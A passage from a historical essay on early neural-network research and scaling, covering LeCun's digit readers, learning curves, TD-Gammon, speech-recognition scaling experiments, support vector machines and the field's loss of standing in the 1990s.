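Training took 23 passes through the examples and three days on a Sun-4 workstation. The network then misread 5.0% of the new digits. Rejecting the 12.1% of digits it classified with the least confidence reduced the error rate on the rest to 1%. The group also tried an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 40 units, in which every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. It had 10,690 weights, slightly more than the other network, and misread 8.1% of the new digits.

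LeCun and his colleagues concluded that the network succeeded because its weights were constrained. Following Baum and Haussler's theory, they recommended designs with more connections and fewer weights. But the successful network also did six times as much arithmetic on each digit as the ordinary one, because it used each weight several times. Sharing weights made up for scarce examples with extra computing. Versions with fewer groups of units, which needed less computing, did worse.

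The group soon took the idea further in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989). The new network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 weights, because the researchers had removed weights that contributed little. Its error rate was 3.4%, compared with 5.0% for the earlier network, but the new test set included 700 printed digits, all of which it classified correctly. On the handwritten digits, of which there were as many as in the earlier test, it made about 92 errors, or 4.6%. It was therefore slightly more accurate than the earlier network, with a quarter of the weights.

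Both papers end with the remark that scaling was "far better than one would expect" from results on small, artificial problems. The DARPA panel's rule of thumb was one pass through the data for each example, which would have meant 7,291 passes for the first network and more than two and a half years on the Sun. LeCun's group thought that 23 passes were enough because real data are repetitive, and a network that learns from one handwritten 3 learns a good deal about the next. The result was direct evidence, on a practical task, against the worry about scaling that Minsky and Papert had drawn from parity and exclusive or.

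Three days was a short run by the standards of the time. Alex Waibel had reported an 18-day run on a small supercomputer for a speech network less than a third the size. In *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (1989), Witbrock and Zagha wrote that a typical run took about a week and that the cost of computing had hindered attempts at large tasks.

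### The same network in 2022

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the first zip-code network to find out how much faster computers, better methods and more data had each contributed to progress since 1989. The original digits seem to be lost, so he used a later collection, MNIST, and shrank its images to 16 × 16 pixels. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times as fast as the original three days.

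He then changed one thing after another:

| Change | Training examples | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| Modern output units and measure of error | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| Method that adapts the step size for each weight | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Pictures shifted at random by up to one point | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Simpler hidden units, some switched off at random during training | 7,291 | 1.59% |
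| Original design with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the modern changes with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

Each of the first five rows includes the changes above it. Better methods removed about 60% of the errors, and seven times as much data removed about a third. Karpathy's digits were not the ones LeCun's group used. He also judged every change on the same test digits, which probably makes the later figures slightly too good.

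The table also separates methods from data too sharply. The largest single gain among the methods came from shifting the pictures, which makes new examples out of old ones, and this required 60 passes instead of 23. The version with 1.59% errors needed 80 passes, which Karpathy estimated would have taken almost 12 days in 1989.

Training on more data would have taken far longer. He made 100 passes through the 50,000 examples, or five million presentations, compared with about 168,000 in the original run. At the Sun-4's speed, this would have taken 89 days. The first six runs in the table would have occupied one workstation for about four months, assuming 23 passes for those without a stated number. A faster computer therefore did not change the error rate of the original design, but, as Moravec had argued in 1976, it let a researcher try more improvements.

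Small changes to the design did not improve Karpathy's results further, and he thought that someone sent back to 1989 with modern knowledge would eventually need a bigger computer to make progress. This was a judgement, because he did not test a much larger network of the same kind.

LeCun's group got more data during the 1990s. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues trained a successor with about 60,000 weights on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits. The error rate on new digits fell with each increase, reaching 0.95% with the full set. Adding 540,000 artificially distorted copies lowered it to 0.8%. By Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb, the network would have needed six million examples to reach 1%.

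### Dean's sixty-four processors

Other people tried to get more computing power by training one network on many processors. Jeff Dean, who later led AI research at Google, wrote his eight-page undergraduate thesis on this at the University of Minnesota in 1990. Synced's *Jeff Dean’s 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018) described the thesis after Dean posted a copy online.

Dean compared dividing the examples among the processors with dividing the network among them, two methods that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had tried on the Warp. In his version of the second method, the processors pass examples along in a stream, so one processor can start on a new example while the others finish the previous one.

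When processors divide the examples, they must all finish and add up their results before changing the weights. With one digit on each of 64 processors, a pass through the zip-code examples would give about 114 changes to the weights instead of 7,291. LeCun's group had found that training was much faster when the weights changed after every example rather than after many, especially with large and repetitive collections. When processors divide the network, they can still change the weights after every example, but they have to exchange many more messages.

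Dean's thesis was about how much faster networks could train, not whether a larger network would make fewer errors, though he believed it would. In a 2022 essay, he recalled being convinced that networks could solve more interesting problems if 64 processors trained them instead of one. He wrote that he had been far too optimistic, because the networks needed about a million times the computing power of 1990.

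Hinton's rule that training time grows as the cube of the number of weights already implied that 64 processors, even if they ran 64 times as fast as one, could train a network only four times as large in the same time. Dean's figure of a million times is also about right for 2012, when networks became the leading method for recognising objects. One training run of the zip-code network took about 11 billion interconnects, not counting the extra computation for learning. The network that Alex Krizhevsky trained on photographs in 2012 took roughly 7 × 10¹⁶, about seven million times as many.

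### Predicting errors from small runs

In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and three colleagues at Bell Labs proposed training each design on a few small sets of examples and calculating from the results how it would do on the full set. They wanted to avoid spending weeks of computing on designs that would turn out badly.

They started from a common observation. With few examples, a network fits its training set well and does badly on new cases. As the number of examples, l, grows, the training errors rise, the errors on new cases fall, and the two approach the same level, a:

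error on new examples = a + b ÷ l^α

error on training examples = a − c ÷ l^β

For large training sets they assumed that b = c and α = β. Adding the two equations then gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b ÷ l^α. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the difference is a straight line, which a researcher can draw from small runs and extend to larger ones.

Suppose a network trained on 3,000 examples gets 1% of them wrong and 7% of new ones. With 12,000 examples the figures are 2.5% and 5.5%. Both pairs add up to 8%, so a is 4%. Quadrupling the number of examples halved the difference between the two error rates, from 6 points to 3, so α is 0.5. With 48,000 examples the difference should halve again to 1.5 points, giving an error of 4.75% on new examples. No amount of data will bring this network's error on new examples below 4%, so a researcher who needs 3% should try another design.

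Cortes and her colleagues tested the method on single-layer networks and on a larger one for reading digits. From the results of training on 12,000 digits, they correctly predicted that a new design would beat an older one when both were trained on all 60,000.

Extrapolation of this kind can fail. *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, by Müller, Finke and colleagues, used a Connection Machine to test a related theory by the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari. As Amari had predicted, with very many examples the gap between the error and its final level shrank in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of examples. With a moderate number the error fell faster, so extrapolating from that range would have overestimated the improvement from more data. Physicists had also studied idealised networks whose error stays high for a long time and then drops suddenly, and small runs do not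 show that the drop is coming. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, covers cases where performance gets worse with more data.

Some commentators in the 2020s have credited the Bell Labs paper with the first scaling law, which usually means a formula for how the error falls as the network, the training set and the amount of computing grow. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell as a power of the number of examples. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended such formulas to include the size of the network and the computing used to train it, and companies began to use them to plan their largest models.

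The best argument for the claim is that the 1993 formula has the same mathematical form as the curve for examples, with the useful addition of a floor. However, the formula doesn't include the size of the network, so a researcher who doubled the hidden units had to measure a, b and α again. It also wasn't the first formula to connect error with the amount of data. Baum and Haussler's 1989 rule of thumb, rearranged, makes the error equal to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. It therefore covered both network size and data, but it was a rough guide from theory that fitted real networks badly. The phrase "scaling laws" was in use in the 1990s, when Müller and colleagues called Amari's results "universal asymptotic scaling laws".

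Cortes and her colleagues developed an early practical method for predicting the results of a large training run from small ones. They used it to decide which networks not to train. In the 2020s, scaling laws led companies to pay for larger runs, which was not the aim of the researchers in 1993.

### Backgammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM, whose parity experiments had given discouraging results, found a task with an unlimited supply of examples in backgammon. His program TD-Gammon learned the game by playing against itself. Its network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. To choose a move, the program tried every legal one and picked the one that led to the position with the best estimate.

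Nobody told the network the right estimate for a position in the middle of a game. Instead the program compared each estimate with the one that followed it:

change in weight = step size × (next estimate − this estimate) × slope of this estimate

If the estimate was 0.55 before a move and 0.60 after it, the program adjusted the weights to make the earlier estimate a little higher. At the end of the game it used the actual result in place of the next estimate, and over many games the results came to affect the estimates for earlier positions. The full method, which Richard Sutton had published in 1988, also adjusts the estimates for positions further back in the game.

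In his first experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the positions of the pieces. Networks that had learned from their own play beat similar networks trained on a very large set of expert moves. When he added inputs that described strategic features, the program came close to expert level. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the later versions. The figures here come from the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*.

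| Version | Training games | Moves considered ahead | Result against leading players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | 1 | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | 2 | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | 2 | Lost 1 point in 40 games |

The matches were too short to establish the steady progress with more training that the table seems to show. The score of a single game varies by about three points either way, so luck alone can easily move the total of 40 games by 19 points. A better comparison is an estimate of how many points each side lost through poor moves in the 1993 match. By this estimate, Version 2.1 lost 0.163 points a game, and its opponent, the former world champion Bill Robertie, lost 0.188.

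It is also hard to say how much the size of the network contributed. The earliest version had 40 hidden units and most later ones had 80, but sources disagree about version 2.0, which has 40 in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning and 80 in the encyclopedia. Version 2.0 also searched further ahead than its predecessor, so the match results cannot separate the effects of training games, hidden units and search.

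Training on this scale took an unusual amount of computing. If a game has about 55 moves, with about 20 legal choices for each, and the network has about 200 inputs and 80 hidden units, then:

1,500,000 games × 55 moves × 20 choices × 16,000 weights ≈ 26 trillion interconnects

That is about 2,400 times as many as the zip-code network needed. A Sun 3 of 1988 would have taken more than three years, and Hammerstrom's typical workstation of 1995 about a month. TD-Gammon is therefore a good example of a result that faster machines made possible, and Tesauro had no shortage of data.

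Other researchers had trouble repeating TD-Gammon's success on other problems. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University argued in the mid-1990s that much of the success came from the nature of backgammon. They started with a network of about 4,000 weights, made small random changes, and moved the weights towards any changed version that beat the current one. This crude procedure, which did not use back-propagation, also produced a competent player. They suggested that backgammon suits a program that plays itself because the dice keep producing new positions and a weak player can still win. Their program played well below TD-Gammon's level, but their result gave reason to doubt that a million games of self-play would do as much for chess.

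### Size matters

The most systematic test of scale came from speech recognition. Nelson Morgan's group in Berkeley had spent years building machines to train networks for this task. In 1999 he and Dan Ellis measured how the error rate depended on the size of the network, the amount of speech and the time spent on training, and they named the paper *Size matters* after their finding (Ellis and Morgan, 1999).

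The task was to transcribe radio and television news. The network took in nine consecutive slices of sound and estimated which of 54 phonetic categories the middle slice belonged to. Another program combined these estimates into words. Apart from its size, the network was as simple as possible, with a single hidden layer.

Ellis and Morgan trained networks with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hidden units, each on about 9, 18, 37 and 74 hours of speech. Adding speech or hidden units helped, and adding both helped most. They wrote that they continued "to be surprised" that such a simple system did so well on complex tasks. Increasing the number of weights eightfold had not made the networks worse, provided that the amount of speech grew too.

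They then asked how to use a fixed amount of training time, which allows a large network trained on little speech or a small network trained on a lot. The combinations below all take the same time per pass through the training data. The counts assume 13 numbers for each slice of sound and one slice every 16 milliseconds.

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Weights | Examples | Examples per weight |
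|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74 | 86,000 | 16.7 million | 195 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 171,000 | 8.3 million | 49 |
| 2,000 | 18.5 | 342,000 | 4.2 million | 12 |
| 4,000 | 9.25 | 684,000 | 2.1 million | 3 |

Ellis and Morgan found that the best ratio was about 25 examples per weight, which falls between the two middle rows. The largest network trained on all 74 hours of speech had almost exactly this ratio. A researcher who follows their advice and gets four times as much computing power should therefore double both the size of the network and the amount of data.

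This was close to a scaling law in the modern sense. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked the same question about language models and recommended training on about 20 words or pieces of words for each weight. The two numbers are similar partly by chance, because a slice of sound lasting a few hundredths of a second is not comparable to a word. But both studies used the same method and advised increasing the network and the data in proportion.

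Ellis and Morgan also reported that doubling both the network and the training data seemed to bring smaller and smaller improvements for the largest systems. Each such doubling takes four times the computing. Workstation speed was doubling about every 16 months, so a group with a fixed budget had to wait about 32 months for each step.

Later speech researchers confirmed the importance of size. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) described the networks that had recently transformed the field as "quite similar" to those of earlier decades. The newer networks had more computing power, more recordings and better ways of adjusting the weights. Many people had at first credited the improvement to a new way of choosing the starting weights, but networks that started from random weights did as well on several standard tests. The newer networks also had several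 hidden layers, so size alone doesn't explain the whole improvement.

### Why the results changed few minds

By 1999, work on digits and speech had provided good evidence that larger networks did better when they had more examples, and work on backgammon had provided weaker evidence. Anyone who collected this evidence could have seen that the fears of the early 1990s about large networks were exaggerated. It was much harder to see that scale would one day be enough to recognise any object in a photograph or write fluent text.

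The range of sizes was one obstacle. Between Ellis and Morgan's smallest and largest systems, the computing per pass grew 64 times. Krizhevsky's network of 2012 used millions of times as much computing as the zip-code network. Suppose that each fourfold increase removed a tenth of the errors. Ten such steps would multiply the computing by about a million and leave 35% of the errors, which is a very large gain:

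0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

But ten steps of 32 months take almost 27 years, so a researcher in 1999 who trusted the trend would have expected to get there around 2026. Ellis and Morgan had found that the gains were shrinking, which made the prospect worse. Graphics cards and much higher spending on training shortened the wait in a way that no one could have predicted from the curves of the 1990s.

The results also gave little reason to prefer neural networks to other methods, so a researcher who believed in more data could use it with whichever method was easiest to train. Most speech recognisers in 1999 used a different statistical technique to match sounds to phonetic categories, and that technique also improved with more data. In the Bell Labs group's own comparisons on digits, several quite different methods came within a few tenths of a percentage point of the group's best network.

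Most of the experimenters were not mainly interested in scale. LeCun's group attributed its success to building knowledge about pictures into the network, and Tesauro was testing a way to learn from delayed results. Ellis and Morgan did study size, but only in one step of a speech recogniser, so researchers working on vision or language had little reason to read their paper.

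## Why did neural networks lose standing in the 1990s?

While LeCun, Tesauro and Morgan's group were getting better results from larger networks, most AI students were learning that neural networks were a minor subject. Specialists in machine learning, the branch of AI concerned with programs that learn from examples, took networks more seriously. But by the late 1990s many of them had moved to methods that were easier to use and analyse.

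### What textbooks told students

The Oxford computer scientist Wooldridge (2022) posted a thread online about how his AI books treated neural networks. He reported that Elaine Rich's *Artificial Intelligence* (1983), which he thought was the first widely adopted AI textbook, gave perceptrons one paragraph and dismissed them as never having had any success. Rich was writing three years before back-propagation came into wide use, so she had little reason to expect better. In a collection of essays from a 1987 workshop, only the roboticist Rodney Brooks seems to have discussed neural networks, mainly to distinguish them from his own work. This is more surprising, because 2,000 people attended the San Diego conference that year.

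Matt Ginsberg's 1993 textbook explained simple networks clearly but left out back-propagation. Ginsberg objected that networks don't hold knowledge as explicit statements, and he doubted that they would scale. Wooldridge quotes him as writing that the approach "will be in serious difficulty if we need 10^12 thresholding elements".

Wooldridge thought that decades of faster computers had proved Ginsberg wrong. But Ginsberg's figure of 10¹² was for units, and it is about ten times the number of neurons in a human brain. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, has something like ten million units, a hundred thousand times fewer than Ginsberg's figure. Some models of the mid-2020s have about 10¹² weights. Ginsberg's warning applied only if networks needed about 10¹² units to be useful, and they became useful with far fewer.

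Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the standard textbook, explained back-propagation in full. Russell and Norvig thought simple feed-forward networks were promising for learning complicated mappings but did not yet meet the need for a comprehensive theory of learning. Wooldridge gives a broader version of their conclusion, that neural networks "don't form a suitable basis for AI in their present form".

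Examiners at the University of Cambridge, in *Computational Neuroscience* (1996), asked students whether networks provided such a theory. They also asked them to discuss the remark that neural networks are "the second best way of computing just about anything", usually credited to John Denker of Bell Labs, a member of the group that built the zip-code reader. Students had to cover seven issues, including computational efficiency, the ability to explain an answer and the use of prior knowledge.

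Patrick Winston's 1992 textbook gave other students a more practical introduction, teaching back-propagation in a chapter called *Learning by Training Neural Nets*. Its example was a network that learned which of six people were siblings and which were acquaintances, so a reader would have learned how the method worked but not that it could be used to read zip codes.

### How a support vector machine works

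The support vector machine, the main rival to neural networks within machine learning, came from the same laboratory as LeCun's digit readers. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published the first version in 1992. In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended it to cases where no boundary classifies every training example correctly.

Suppose a program must use one measurement to separate "no" examples at 1 and 2 from "yes" examples at 6 and 9. Any boundary between 2 and 6 classifies all four correctly. A support vector machine picks 4, because that is as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. The examples at 2 and 6 fix the boundary and are called support vectors. Moving the examples at 1 and 9 further away would not change the boundary.

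With many measurements the boundary is a plane, and each example gets a score, which is a weighted sum of its measurements plus a constant. The program looks for weights that give every "yes" example a score of at least 1 and every "no" example a score of at most −1. It then minimises:

½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (total shortfall of examples that miss their target)

Smaller weights make the gap between the classes wider, and C sets how heavily to penalise the examples that fall short. In the example above, a weight of 0.5 and a constant of −2 give a score of −1 at 2 and +1 at 6. The width of the gap is 2 divided by the weight, so here it is 4.

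Few real problems have a straight boundary, so the program adds new inputs calculated from the old ones. If the "yes" examples form a ring around the "no" examples, no straight line separates them, but a threshold on x² + y², the squared distance from the centre, does. For pictures this looks hopeless, because an image of 400 points has more than a billion different products of four points. The program avoids calculating them because it only ever needs to compare pairs of examples, and it can do so from the original inputs. With two inputs and products of two, the comparison of examples x and z is:

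(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

The right-hand side compares the examples on three new inputs, and the left-hand side gives the same number without creating those inputs. For the pictures, this takes about 400 multiplications instead of more than a billion.

The program minimises a bowl-shaped expression with a single lowest point, which standard methods find. Two researchers who use the same examples, kind of product and C therefore get the same classifier. With back-propagation they would probably get different networks, depending on the random starting weights, the step size and when each stopped training.

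In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton called support vector machines a "clever reincarnation of perceptrons". The comparison is fair because a support vector machine, like the perceptron in Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, takes a weighted vote among features it does not learn. Hinton objected that it therefore can't learn several layers of features, each built on the one below.

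### Vapnik's criticism and the appeal of theory

Vapnik criticized neural networks in his 1995 book *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*. He wrote that the error has many local minima, so the result depends on the starting weights. Training also converges slowly, and the user has to choose the steepness of the sigmoid, which affects both accuracy and training speed. He concluded that networks were not well-controlled learning machines, though he acknowledged they did well in many applications.

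His alternative rested on a principle he had presented to neural-network researchers a few years earlier. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) compared choosing the classifier that best fits the training examples with a rule that also accounts for each classifier's flexibility. Suppose three classifiers of increasing flexibility get 8%, 3% and 1% of their training examples wrong, and the theoretical allowances for extra error on new examples are 2, 4 and 9 percentage points. The most flexible has the lowest training error, but adding the allowances gives 10%, 7% and 10%, so Vapnik's rule selects the middle one. He reported systematic improvements when he applied these ideas to zip-code recognition.

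The support vector machine suited this principle because a wide gap limits how flexible the classifier is, however many inputs it has. Theory also brought prestige. The statistician Leo Breiman (1995) complained to machine-learning researchers that in statistics "everyone wants to be a theorist", and blamed this partly on envy of sciences based on mathematics.

LeCun, who worked alongside Vapnik, has said that neural networks declined mainly because researchers preferred methods they could analyse theoretically. In an interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, recorded soon after he left Meta in about 2025, he recalled that support vector machines and probabilistic methods had pushed networks out although networks "really worked very well". He thought favouring methods because they could be analysed was "completely wrong methodologically". He was defending his own work decades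 later, but a comparison that he and Vapnik published together in 1995 supports part of his account.

### The Bell Labs comparison

In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, eleven Bell Labs researchers, including LeCun and Jackel, tested the laboratory's methods on the same handwritten digits. They had to make a new collection to keep the comparison fair. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had run a competition in which census workers wrote the training digits and uncooperative high-school students wrote the test digits. Many entrants had error rates below 1% on digits like those they had trained on but did much worse on the students' digits. Vapnik's theory assumes that new examples resemble the training examples, so the group mixed the two sources. The result was MNIST, which Karpathy used in 2022.

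The group trained each method on 60,000 digits and tested it on 10,000 others. The times are for a Sparc 10 workstation. LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 are larger versions of the zip-code network, with about 17,000 and 60,000 weights.

| Method | Errors on new digits | Training time (days) | Time to read one digit (seconds) | Memory (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer of weights | 8.4% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
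| Copy the label of the most similar examples | 2.4% | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| The same, ignoring small distortions | 1.1% | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Ordinary network, 300 hidden units | 1.6% | 7 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 | 0.03 | 0.068 |
| LeNet 5* | 0.9% | 20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Three LeNet 4 networks together* | 0.7% | 35 | About 0.05† | 0.21 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 10 | 2 | 11 |

\* Training included extra, artificially distorted digits.
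† The paper's chart gives 0.5, but according to its text, the computation is about 1.75 times that of one network.

The most accurate system combined three networks, each trained on different digits. The group trained the second on a mixture in which the first got half the digits wrong, and the third on digits where the other two disagreed. The program then added up their answers. The group estimated that people misread about 0.2% of digits.

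The support vector machine tied with LeNet 4 and, given the group's margin of error of about 0.1 points, was not far behind LeNet 5. This was impressive because, unlike the LeNets, it had no built-in knowledge of images. LeCun and his colleagues pointed out that it would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. The ordinary network, which also had no built-in knowledge of images, made nearly 50% more errors than the support vector machine. A researcher with a new problem and no idea what structure to build into a network had good reason to try the support vector machine.

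The networks were much faster at reading digits. The support vector machine kept about 25,000 of the training digits and compared every new digit with them, so it would have taken ten seconds to read a five-digit zip code, compared with a fifth of a second for the networks. The group expected the networks' advantage to "become more striking" as training sets grew. With ten times as many examples, and the same share of them kept, the support vector machine would need 110 megabytes of memory and 20 seconds per digit, while LeNet 5 would need no more memory or time than before.

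The group also said that five years earlier it had not even considered a network as complex as LeNet 5, which would have taken several months to train and needed more data than anyone had. LeCun and his colleagues gave slow hardware as a reason for having used small networks, not for giving up on neural networks.

The laboratory did not split into hostile camps over these results. Vapnik co-wrote an undated abstract, *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, with LeCun, Bengio and others during their time at AT&T Labs. They named neural networks and support vector machines as examples of the same family of methods, and wrote that few recently proposed methods could handle many inputs and very large numbers of examples.

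### Two bets

The ordinary network in the comparison had about 123,300 weights but was trained on only 60,000 examples, and the group called it "somewhat of a mystery" that such networks did well. They suspected that the small weights early in training limit a network's flexibility. Bartlett proved a theorem based on a similar idea a year later.

Lawrence Jackel, who headed the group, and Vapnik made a bet about this puzzle in the same year. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, of why large networks trained by back-propagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but added that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large networks of that kind. Hinton showed the written bet in his 2012 lecture.

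Vapnik won the bet about theory. Bartlett's theorem came closest to what Jackel had predicted, but researchers still disagreed about the explanation in the 2020s. Jackel won the bet about use, since banks were still reading cheques with neural networks after 2000, and Microsoft researchers were training them on graphics cards in 2005. Hinton said that both men had been wrong, because a shortage of computing power and data had held large networks back. His criticism applies better to Vapnik's forecast than to Jackel's, which was about what people would understand.

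### How far did they fall?

The most quoted evidence of the decline comes from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), in which the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour in the previous five years. In 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, which neural-network researchers had founded in the 1980s, pointed out that papers were less likely to be accepted if their titles contained "neural networks" and more likely if they mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another) or variational methods (ways to approximate difficult probability calculations).

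Simard and his colleagues did not say how strong the effect was. It does not necessarily mean that reviewers were prejudiced, because people with stronger results may have moved to the newer subjects. Still, the organisers of a conference named after neural computation thought the pattern worth announcing.

Accounts differ on when the decline happened. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) puts it before the 1990s, when both symbolic AI and neural networks "seemed to have flopped". Simard and his colleagues, writing much closer to the events, put it at about 1998. That date fits Hinton's recollection of the late 1990s and LeCun's recollection that everyone had lost interest by the time his long paper on reading cheques came out in 1998.

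LeCun also recalled that the loss of standing lasted beyond the 1990s. In 2007 the same conference turned down a workshop on "deep learning", a name that he, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had adopted partly because people mocked "neural networks". They held the workshop unofficially, and hundreds of people came. In 2011, by his account, all three reviewers for a computer-vision conference rejected a paper in which his network labelled every point in an image about fifty times as fast as its nearest rival.

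### Where people kept using them

Engineers kept using neural networks while theorists lost interest. Joel Davis of the Office of Naval Research wrote in 1995 that most commercial programs for reading printed or handwritten characters used a neural network to classify them and ordinary software for the rest of the work. Credit-card companies, psychologists and Morgan's speech group in Berkeley also continued to use networks.

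Reading cheques was the largest use for which there are figures. Active Archives, in a note adapted from Wikipedia, says the Bell Labs system read over 10% of US cheques in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Americans wrote about 42 billion cheques in 2000, so 10% would be more than 11 million a day. AT&T researchers reported only several million a day in 1998, so the 10% figure is plausible only if use kept growing.

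The Navy found a use for neural networks that did not depend on labelled examples of failure. Mark Gluck of Rutgers University trained a network on the vibrations of healthy helicopter gearboxes. The network learned to reproduce each pattern after passing it through a narrow hidden layer, an unsupervised method that Hinton had described in 1989. Such a network reproduces familiar vibrations well but not unfamiliar ones, so a large error is a warning. The system indicated a fault in a Marine Corps CH-46 that seemed to be in good order, and engineers who removed the transmission found three possibly serious gear faults that the crew had missed. The agency that paid for the work reported this one success but gave no count of false alarms.

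### Did anyone leave because computers were too slow?

Few people wrote down why they gave up neural networks, and those who discussed the decline at the time seldom mentioned hardware. Simard and his colleagues said that research had slowed because people thought training required "arcane black magic". Skapura (1996), in *Building Neural Networks*, described the same difficulty in his classes at the University of Houston–Clear Lake, where most students grasped the theory quickly but struggled to apply it to a problem of their own. Slides from MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004) noted that networks don't explain their answers and cited Blum and Rivest's proof that training can be impractically hard, two problems that faster computers do little to solve.

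LeCun stopped working on neural networks for reasons unrelated to computer speed. AT&T split up in 1996, and the engineers who turned his group's work into products went to another company. The patents on his kind of network went to NCR, a maker of bank machines, and he said nobody there knew what such a network was. He spent about five years on compressing scanned documents for the internet and returned to neural networks in 2002.

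People who did complain about speed mostly stayed in the field or sold hardware. The designers of the Ni1000 chip complained in 1995 that some networks learned very slowly, but they were offering a remedy. Slow training was one of Vapnik's three criticisms. On the Bell Labs digits, his method took 10 days to train and LeNet 4 took 14, so speed alone gave little reason to switch. In 2012 Hinton offered a correction to what people had believed in the 1990s, saying that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small.

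Slow computers probably contributed more than these statements suggest, because they made the "black magic" worse. Designers had to find good settings for a network by trial and error, and training LeNet 4 ten times would have taken a workstation 140 days. Support vector machines had far fewer settings to choose. Simard and his colleagues suspected that researchers had developed some of the specialised tricks of the 1990s only because computers were slow.

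By 2003 their machines were about thirty times as fast as those of the 1995 comparison, which would cut a 14-day run to about 11 hours. They dropped most of the tricks, trained a simple network with shared weights for hundreds of passes through the data, and randomly distorted the training digits to imitate the wobble of a writer's hand. The network misread 0.4% of the MNIST digits, the best result they knew of. The best support vector machine on their list, also trained on distorted digits, misread 0.6%.

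## Do later histories match the record?

In 2012, nine years after Simard's group reported its result on digits, Krizhevsky's network won the main competition in image recognition. Histories of neural networks could now end in success, and many of the people who have told them since took part in the events. Four claims recur in their accounts and in popular versions, and documents from the time support each only in part: *Perceptrons* killed the field, nobody at the time blamed hardware, researchers abandoned neural networks in the late 1990s, and faster machines alone brought them back.

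### The people who told the story

In talks in the mid-2010s, Geoffrey Hinton said four things had been wrong with back-propagation in 1986. Labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, and researchers had chosen starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of hidden unit. He gave smaller figures in his 2012 lecture, but there he was discussing the 1990s. Workstations became roughly a hundred times faster between 1986 and 1995, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to.

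In a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio wrote that neural networks were "largely forsaken by the machine-learning community" in the late 1990s, and that a small group of researchers revived interest in deep networks around 2006. All three belonged to that group, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, a major computing prize.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland won image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks run on graphics cards, rejects much of this version. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) credits many central ideas to earlier researchers in Ukraine, Finland and Japan, and to his own group. His dates are often a useful correction, but he is also arguing for his own share of the credit.

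Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computing eventually beat methods that rely on people's knowledge of a problem. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. Sutton had published the learning method behind TD-Gammon, so the lesson favoured his own kind of work. He had also sat on the DARPA study's theory panel, which had put much less weight on hardware. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. She gave neural networks as an example of an idea that had to wait decades for suitable machines.

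The historians had less to gain. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) draws on interviews with the main American researchers and their funders, many of which he conducted during a visit in the autumn of 1989. He published a later version as *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). His stake was in the theory that evidence alone never ends a scientific dispute and that one side wins by gathering more allies and resources. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing who studied AI at Manchester in the early 1990s, wrote a series of essays that includes *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), published in Communications of the ACM. Yuxi Liu, in an essay on the perceptron controversy, put more weight on technical limits. In his view, the first wave ended because researchers could not scale up their networks, and the second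 began when back-propagation allowed them to.

### What ended the first wave

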